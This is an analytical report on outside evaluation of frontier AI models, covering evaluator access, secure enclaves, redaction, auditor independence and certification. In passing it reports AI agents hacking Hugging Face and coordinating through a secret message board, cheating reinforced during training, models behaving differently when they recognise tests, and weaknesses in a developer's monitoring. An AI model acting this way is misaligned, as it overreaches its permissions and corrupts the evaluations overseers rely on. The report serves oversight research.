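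A developer can still decide which evaluators get access. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body allowed to assess its safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week, the institute published a warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. The institute was therefore able to give the public a useful finding quickly, even though the model was kept highly secret.

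Access to training is much rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had worked together through a secret message board.

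MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how OpenAI could fix it. OpenAI disclosed in its own report that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the behaviour was then reinforced. That was candid, but the outside investigators had no remit to check this account of training, which is the information that would help most in preventing another incident.

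METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

### Contracts, reading rooms and small teams

A secrecy agreement is the easiest protection to set up. The developer and evaluator list the confidential material, name the people who may see it, and agree on what the evaluator can publish and what happens if she breaks the agreement. This deters her from passing on what she learns, but it doesn't stop a hacker, and a small nonprofit could never compensate the developer for a stolen frontier model. The agreement may also prevent the evaluator from warning anyone about what she finds, unless it lets her speak to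 regulators. Accountants have a professional duty of secrecy with standard exceptions, but AI evaluators mostly have to negotiate their terms each time.

A reading room protects against copying and against hackers who break into the evaluator's systems. The evaluator travels to the company, leaves her phone and laptop outside, and reads the documents on a company computer that records what she opens. Staff may check her notes before she leaves. Illinois will let developers insist on most of this. A reading room suits documents better than experiments, because the evaluator can't easily use her own software. The company can also see which files she opens and may work out what she suspects.

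Companies can instead send evaluators monitored laptops. This saves travel, but a laptop is easier to steal than a room.

The most sensitive material may need a smaller team. In company mergers, a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential figures and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could likewise let two of its ten staff read the details of a new training method and tell the other eight only whether the method affected the conclusion. This would reduce the number of people who could leak the method, but also the number who could spot a mistake in the two readers' judgement.

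Brundage and colleagues also mention dividing the work so that different auditors see different parts of the company. But if nobody sees the whole, the auditors are more likely to make the abstraction errors the same paper warns about, such as approving each part of a system that is dangerous when assembled. At least one lead auditor should be able to see everything relevant.

Secrecy rules can also exclude good evaluators. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, and a developer may object to an evaluator who also works for its competitors. Working with several companies makes an evaluator more valuable because she can compare them, but it also makes each company worry that she might pass its secrets to the others.

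### Running the tests on the company's machines

Developers can keep a model's weights on their own machines by running the evaluator's tests themselves. The evaluator sends questions, and the developer puts them to the model and returns the answers or scores. Apollo suggests this as one way to test versions of a model saved during training, and would limit how much data could leave the developer's machines.

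The evaluator also has to keep her test questions secret. If they reach the developer, they may end up in the training data of the next model, which would score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. This can happen by accident, and sending questions through a developer's ordinary online service creates the same risk.

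A developer that controls the tests can choose which results to publish. Researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. The evaluator may not know whether the developer tested the right model.

SecureBio tries to limit the damage by keeping some of its tasks private and comparing a model's scores on those with its scores on the shared tasks. A much higher score on the shared tasks would suggest that the model had seen them before. SecureBio also gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train a model to fix particular wrong answers. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, SecureBio may still have to trust the developer not to record the private tasks.

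### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. A master file lets a supplier show its secret to a regulator and hide it from a customer. With an enclave, a developer and an evaluator could combine their secrets without showing them to anybody. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

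1. Either party rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party compares this with the fingerprint it expects, and goes no further if they differ.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads her questions and the code that grades the answers.
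4. Each party reads the other's code and may hide parts of its own. The hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, and none of those functions can send data out.
5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the tests and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. The system could still fail if the chip maker and the cloud company worked together to break it, or if the software had a serious flaw.

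*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reported a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computer took only 71 seconds of that to transfer the material, run the test and return the results.

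In the summer of 2026 the partners tried it with real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had seen before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

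Both tests ran successfully. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test, and it then gave Google a confidential report. The public did not get a safety score, so the pilot gives outsiders evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

The secrecy was also weaker than the design called for. Replacing all of Google's private code with open-source code would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could check everything against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running, and Google also owned the model and supplied the cloud.

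*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written by Google DeepMind staff, states flatly that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. That goes further than the technical report supports. It would be fairer to say that Google would probably have had to abuse its own systems to see them. This is plenty of protection for a test of offensive chatbot answers, but if the prompts were a government's classified questions about weapons, officials would probably want another company to host and verify the enclave.

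An enclave slows computation by less than 5%, according to an Nvidia estimate cited by Trask and colleagues, who name legal agreements and code review as the main burden. Larger models need many processors, and the 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

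The bigger limitation is that AVERI and Singapore received only the model's answers. An enclave can protect a black-box test very well, but the test still shows only how the model responds to inputs. In principle, an evaluator could submit code that examines the model's internals and releases only the findings, but the 2026 pilot didn't try this. An enclave also can't replace interviews with engineers, and it doesn't by itself prove that the model inside is the one customers use.

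### Redacted reports

With redaction, the evaluator writes a full report, the developer marks what it considers confidential, and the public gets the rest. This can keep dangerous instructions and training methods from criminals and competitors. It can also remove the evidence that would let a reader disagree with the conclusion, as happened with much of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Evaluators can make redaction less harmful in two ways. They can state whether their conclusions depend on the hidden material, as METR does. They can also give the full report to people with a duty to act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Letting a regulator read the evidence is a much better check than publicly promising that the redactions were fair.

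### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Some evaluators have agreed on minimum conditions for their work, which their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, publishes as a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups the standard's main requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom in analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

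In its own assessments, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. It chooses the methods, controls the write-up, and discloses which versions it had and for how long. If its access was too limited for a proper assessment, the public report must include that. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

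These conditions are a reasonable minimum and would help readers compare evaluations, but they mostly govern how evaluators behave. If a developer refuses to supply the unfiltered model, SecureBio can complain in its report or decline the work. An evaluator that needs the work may be reluctant to do either.

### What a right of access would have to specify

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by asking developers to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Charnock and colleagues criticise the code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and suggest that their three levels could fill the gap. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers'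 industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, uses similar language, describing outside assessments that are rigorous and secure, "where appropriate".

If a developer and an evaluator disagree about what is appropriate, the developer wins by doing nothing. An enforceable right would need more precise terms. The periods below are only examples:

| Term | Vague version | Enforceable version |
|---|---|---|
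| Scope | Appropriate access | A list of models, records and staff for each type of claim, including models that only employees use |
| Timing | Before release | Six weeks with the final version, and renewed access after a major change |
| Computing budget | Reasonable use | Enough free computing to run every planned test the planned number of times |
| Choice of tests | Tests agreed with the developer | The evaluator chooses, and the developer may not watch or record them |
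| Refusals | Discussion in good faith | Written reasons within two days, an independent decision within a week, and a note in the public report |

The computing budget can determine what an evaluator is able to conclude. Catching a one-in-1,000 failure takes about 3,000 attempts. If each attempt takes an agent an hour and the developer allows ten at a time, the test will take twelve and a half days, running continuously. With 100 at a time, it takes 30 hours. A developer could therefore grant every request for access and still prevent a useful test by keeping the limit on simultaneous attempts low.

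The scope of access has to cover the subjects evaluators can ask about as well as the systems they can examine. Anthropic could drop the question of how it divided its computing power because METR had no right to insist on an answer. But a right to see everything would be excessive for a three-week test of one product and would create needless risks. Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportional to the danger and to the confidence the audit is supposed to give.

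Refusals need a quick decision because a developer can stall until a release. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation, and would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds something without a good reason. This resembles a financial auditor's power to disclaim an opinion. Auditors should draw such inferences carefully, since a company might refuse to show the weights out of ordinary caution. Refusing to show the date of a safety test is much more suspicious.

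The right of access should also depend on the evaluator's security, because a developer shouldn't have to hand training records to an organisation that can't protect them. But someone other than the developer should decide whether the evaluator's precautions are good enough, or developers will have an easy excuse to refuse access.

### What would settle the dispute

A larger version of Anthropic's experiment would show how much each kind of access helps evaluators find faults. A developer could plant several faults in a model and randomly assign perhaps 20 teams to different degrees of access, with the same time and computing power. If teams with the weights found no more faults than teams with raw reasoning and the filters off, developers would have a strong case for keeping the weights private. If training records helped most, as Apollo expects, lawmakers should concentrate on access to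 those. The teams should also examine a model without planted faults, to measure how often deeper access produces false alarms.

The risk of leaks is harder to measure because careful theft goes undetected. Evaluators could publish reports of their security incidents, as METR did, and developers could plant harmless false details in the material they share and watch for them to appear elsewhere. A few years of results from many engagements would give both sides better evidence of the risk than anecdotes.

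Developers could also let a trusted outsider check whether their redactions were necessary, and publish the redacted passages once they would no longer help a competitor or an attacker. Many training secrets may be outdated within a year or two because the field moves so fast. Readers could then use the published passages to check whether the evidence had supported the evaluator's conclusion.

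## Can auditors stay independent of the companies that pay them?

An auditor who can see every file may still go easy on a developer because she wants its business next year. Suppose her firm makes $200,000 a year in profit from auditing an AI developer. If satisfied, the developer would probably stay for five more years, bringing the firm another $1 million in profit. She then finds that the developer finished a required safety test two days after releasing its model. If there is a 60% chance that the developer will drop her firm for reporting this, reporting it would cost the firm $600,000 in expected profit.

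If she leaves it out, there might be a 5% chance that someone finds out, which would cost the firm $5 million in fines and other business. The expected loss is only $250,000, so the firm is $350,000 better off if she is lenient.

A supervisor could change the evaluator's incentives by repeating one audit in five. If the repeat always exposed the omission, the expected penalty would rise to at least $1 million. Raising the penalty itself above $12 million would work only in theory, because a small evaluator would go bankrupt long before paying it. A third option is to remove the developer's power to replace her, so that she would lose nothing by reporting honestly.

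### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

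Under the old system, which dated from 1996, each plant hired an auditor every year to measure its air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

In practice, plants could buy the report they wanted. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably made up some of the measurements instead of taking them.

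Working with the regulator, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
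- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
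| Colleges' readings of the same that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of particle readings exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. A made-up reading just under the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

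The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms. At least in Gujarat, better incentives made a large difference. That bears on a theory in psychology, which Duflo and colleagues discuss, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

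About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

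The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. Paying auditors from a pool doesn't stop a plant from shopping for a lenient one, and repeat checks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment also fails if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

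### Applying this to AI

Gujarat had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of decertification, but its auditors still invented readings. This suggests that a licence alone may not be enough to keep AI auditors honest. A licensing body has to find out when an auditor is wrong, and in Gujarat nobody routinely repeated the measurements.

The remedy is harder to copy in AI, which has few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised AI evaluators and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. If only three organisations could lead an audit, a developer would soon know all of them well, even if a lottery chose among them. The lottery might also assign biology specialists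 to check whether a model deceives its supervisors.

Repeat checks work best when there is a right answer. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney, and a second AI evaluator can rerun hacking tests on a saved copy of the same model or check the date of a test in the logs. Supervisors could tie evaluators' pay to their accuracy in this kind of work. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a company has shown that its model poses a low risk of catastrophe, and a bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator would reward conventional answers.

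Gujarat's regulator also had power over the plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. AI developers can usually refuse an audit, and even the Illinois Act lets them choose their auditor and limits fines to $3 million per violation. More honest reports may therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed that of textile factories.

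### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, resemble AI evaluators more closely in some ways. A few firms dominate the business, the borrower usually pays for the grade, and the grade is a judgement about the future that nobody can check by repeating a measurement.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex securities built from other debts. The team that monitored the securities was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

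Neither study assigned agencies at random, so differences in methods or staff could explain part of the results. But the studies suggest that the problem in Gujarat also affects large, sophisticated firms whose work depends on expert judgement.

Reforms have mostly let borrowers keep choosing and paying the credit rating agencies that rate their debt. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment up front, so that an agency would not have to please a borrower to get paid. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, but Congress ordered a study instead, and borrowers still choose their agencies. Duflo and her colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors in any industry.

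### Money, credits and access

AI assessment organisations generally get their money from a mixture of donations and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers.

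METR does accept large amounts of free computing credits from AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that credits are worth cash and that METR cannot call itself independent while taking millions of dollars' worth. The total is probably large, since METR was slow to notice the theft of about $600,000 of credits.

The objection is fair for some of the credits. A company that lets an evaluator run its model for free during a test is much like one that gives its accountants a desk. But METR also uses credits for its own research and engineering, and it would miss that subsidy. For comparison, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) put the useful funding for each of its main lines of work at around $5 million for 2026.

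Access may influence METR more than money does. In its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR acknowledged that needing good relationships with the companies had affected this decision and others, such as how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

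METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the public report. METR was also unusually frank about its compromises. But they are the compromises one would expect from an evaluator that a company can refuse to work with, and METR made them even though it received no fee.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial part if the credits don't count. The operational part is harder for it to meet, because it needs Anthropic's models, records and permission to do the work.

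### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026 Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies, and critics looked more closely at its staff and donors. Much of the argument was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies.

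Curi gave two examples. The first was that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The second was that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

Gyges traced links between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient's own main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to the company's president. Coefficient also paid for the research centre from which METR split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, Gyges wrote, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient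 funded. Gyges suspects this money was always likely to go to METR, but admits to having no proof.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found similar links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about oil company evaluators backed by charities that got their money from investors in BP and Shell.

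The comparison shows well how this looks from outside, but it is less helpful for predicting which way an evaluator will lean. A donor who owns part of Anthropic gains from a reassuring report, but he may also fund AI safety because he fears a catastrophe, and would then want evaluators to be strict. Shared funding probably does more to make evaluators alike than to push them in one direction. If a dozen organisations hire from the same circle and worry about the same dangers, they may all miss the same problem, so a second opinion from one of them is worth less than it seems.

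METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports do not seem lenient. But outsiders can't tell how many other criticisms METR left out, especially since Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. Readers depend more on an evaluator's independence when they can check less of its work.

### The evaluators' replies

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. This is true and explains the conflict of interest, but doesn't remove it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them.

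METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under a useful test in its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff should write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether publishing them would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". But METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think, which weakens the test. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would cost little and be more convincing.

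Gyges attacks Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors, but METR can also fairly reply that it never claimed to be one. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called its early work with companies informal and wrote that it did not yet have the formal access commitments evaluators need. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, would rather have companies publish evidence about risk than ask the public to rely on anyone's opaque judgement. That would make an evaluator's friendships matter less, though only for evidence that is safe to publish.

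Evaluators may also want to avoid seeming to have a political agenda. Epoch AI's *Support us* states that the research group does not lobby or advocate any position on AI policy. A licensing body could ask the same of auditors, but it would lose some good people, because many evaluators entered the field wanting stricter rules.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
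|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding, past jobs and family ties | Readers can discount a report | The conflict remains, and readers must guess how much to discount |
| Ban on auditing one's own work | Auditors don't grade policies or safeguards they designed | Some of the people who know a system best can't audit it |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less reason to please a past or future employer | Fewer experts are available |
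| Limit on income from one client | The auditor can afford to lose any client | There may be too few clients to comply |
| Assignment by a third party | Developers can't shop for an auditor or dismiss a strict one | The auditor may lack the right skills or the developer's trust |
| Levy on developers | An honest report doesn't endanger the fee | A law or industry agreement has to create the fund, and someone has to run it |
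| Payment by insurers | The payer wants an accurate estimate of the risk | Insurers have little interest in losses above the policy limit |
| Payment by business customers | The payer wants to know whether the product is safe | Each customer would rather let another pay |
| Payment by government | The auditor has no client to please | Politicians can cut the budget or press for a convenient answer |

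The first four remedies are the easiest to introduce because they leave the developer in charge of hiring, but the shortage of experts still complicates them. Many people who could audit a frontier developer own shares in one, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the company they audit, but let other team members hold one if they disclose it. Likewise, someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit without leading it. These are reasonable compromises for now, provided the lead auditor actually directs the work.

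A ban on auditing one's own work might limit what METR can evaluate. METR helped develop the idea that companies should strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. It seems acceptable for METR to check whether a company follows such a policy. But judging whether that kind of policy is good enough is closer to auditing its own work, so someone else should do that.

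Limits on how much income an auditor can get from one client would be hard to meet because there are few frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where dependence on one client becomes a concern. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Auditors could reduce each client's share by also working for companies that build products on frontier models, but one large contract with a frontier company could still exceed the limit.

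A levy could be as small as 0.2% of revenue. The smallest company covered by the Illinois Act has revenue of just over $500 million, so it would pay about $1 million, which is roughly the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. But a levy only changes where the fee comes from. If developers could still pick the auditor, they could pick a lenient one, as the Gujarat researchers warned, so it makes sense to introduce a levy together with a system that assigns auditors.

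The body that assigns auditors could keep a list of qualified organisations and choose at random among those suited to the kind of audit. A developer could reject one name for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a close competitor. This would work only if auditors also had a right of access, because a developer could otherwise refuse to show them anything.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and describe insurers as natural clients for auditors because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Payment by insurers works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. An insurer that has sold a $100 million policy loses the same amount whether the damage is $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger disaster. Developers could also switch to an insurer that asks fewer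 questions.

The same paper recommends no particular payment model because there is little evidence about how the alternatives work, but it calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026. Instead, the six companies in the accord have until 31 December to hire auditors of their own choosing.

### A trial for AI auditors

Regulators could repeat the Gujarat experiment in the wider AI industry, where there are many more companies. They might take 400 businesses that use AI to screen job applicants, let half choose and pay their auditors as usual, and assign the rest auditors paid from a common fund. A separate team would repeat one test in five in both groups. If the assigned auditors approved far fewer faulty systems, lawmakers would have a strong reason to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. If both groups of auditors did equally well, disclosure and repeat checks might be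 enough.

There are too few frontier developers to run a trial like this by company, but regulators could randomly assign individual safety claims instead. If ten developers each had twelve claims to check in a year, a lottery could assign 60 of the 120 to auditors the developers chose and the other 60 to auditors from the common list. The second checks would have to focus on claims with clear answers, such as those about test scores and dates.

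Such a trial would not measure the pressure on evaluators to protect their access, which affects even those who take no fee. To examine that pressure, a supervisor could compare the drafts that evaluators send to companies with the reports they publish, and ask about every criticism missing from the published version. It should also interview the evaluators, because some criticisms never reach a draft.

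## Is there enough agreed knowledge to certify an AI evaluator?

An honest evaluator with access to every file can still reach the wrong conclusion if she runs a poor test. A licensing body would have to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and several industry groups argue that nobody yet knows how.

### The objection that licensing is premature

When Illinois senators first debated their audit bill in May 2026, the Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI, a newspaper publisher. Senators amended the bill within about a week to clarify who could do the work. TechNet, a technology trade association, still objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The final Act requires auditors to have experience employing or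 contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, but does not require them to pass an exam.

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups had opposed California's register of auditors in 2025 for similar reasons. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards for audits, strong rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex work. According to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), they feared that compulsory audits would be costly and inconsistent, and could damage trust in both AI and auditing. They wanted companies to gain experience through voluntary outside assessments or self-assessments first.

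The same letter asked for certified auditors who would face legal consequences for misconduct and owe their clients a duty of confidentiality, so the groups did not oppose certification in principle. But they objected that no framework exists while opposing a bill that would have started one.

In August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) made a more consistent case against SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs). It argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before it designates verifiers. The bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts might trust an organisation because the state had designated it. This is the best argument for waiting, since a licence that people trust without good reason could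 do more harm than no licence. The industry is divided, however, as OpenAI belongs to the alliance but supported both California bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### How other professions learned to measure

The usual reply is that standards grow through practice. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, give three examples. Chicago's grain traders agreed on grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical products that manufacturers insisted were safe. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built a profession around checking companies' accounts. Malackowski and Malackowski founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if Illinois created a similar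 profession for AI.

In their account, a profession forms around a measurement only after people have found a way to make it, which partly supports the objectors. An engineer could overload a wire and see whether it caught fire, and a grain inspector could look for dirt in a sample. If AI evaluators can't yet measure the risk of a catastrophe, these examples are a reason to license them only for what they can measure.

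Accountancy gives the reply more support. New York began examining and licensing public accountants in 1896, but American auditors did not have to perform two of the most basic tests until 1939: watching a company count its stock and asking its customers to confirm their debts. The profession made these tests compulsory after managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, invented about $19 million of stock and customer debts that its auditors had not checked. The delay hurt investors, but a profession already existed that could write the new rules and make its members follow them.

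Supporters of California's register made much the same argument. TechEquity Action, a campaign group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that AI auditing "needs structure and standards to grow". Anthropic argued in 2024 that building a prototype testing regime was the way to learn what standards AI systems should meet. By June 2026, the company wanted compulsory independent evaluation and suggested exploring a licensing system. The voluntary assessments that the Chamber prefers would also give evaluators practice, but other evaluators could learn from them only if companies published the details.

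### What a clean test result shows

Evaluators can measure how often a model fails a particular test. Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot for dangerous medical advice and sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

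If people then use the chatbot a billion times, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but she can't tell that from her test. To lower the upper limit to 1,000 failures, she would need three million trials without a failure. At ten cents a trial, the cost would rise from $300 to $300,000.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every failure. If her grading software misses half of them, the ceiling doubles to 0.2%. The trials must be independent too. If she wrote 30 questions and asked each one 100 times, she would learn little about any questions beyond those 30. If she counts each question once, the shortcut gives a ceiling of 10% for the share of similar questions the chatbot would get wrong.

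Real use differs from tests in ways that more trials can't fix. If 1% of real conversations go on for hours, and a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of those but never in short ones, the public would get dangerous advice in 200,000 of every billion conversations. An evaluator who tested only short conversations could run three million trials without seeing a failure.

Criminals are even harder to account for, because they look for failures deliberately. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning from earlier attempts.

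Nobody can run 3,000 trials of a model escaping human control in the real world. Evaluators instead test related abilities and behaviour, then judge what the results imply about the larger danger. Statistics can help with the tests, but experts disagree on that final judgement.

### Effort and test recognition

Results depend on how hard the tester tries. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI with limited computing power, and 88% with about 172 times as much. Better prompts and tools can also raise a model's score. In tests of safeguards, the tester's skill and persistence matter too. The METR employee who found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring systems in early 2026 had three weeks to look for them, and someone with two days might have reported that the systems were sound.

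A report that a model could not do something means little unless it also describes the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. Two competent evaluators could reach different results because one had more time. A licensing body could require them to report their effort in a standard way, but it would struggle to define how much effort is enough.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Transluce's August 2026 experiment with different users suggested. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such signs were no longer visible in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

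This undermines the statistics in the chatbot example. If a model recognised all 3,000 trials as tests, the clean result would describe only its behaviour in tests, and more trials of the same kind would not help. The average effects Transluce found were small, so test results should not be ignored altogether. But a small average could hide a large change in the few situations that matter most.

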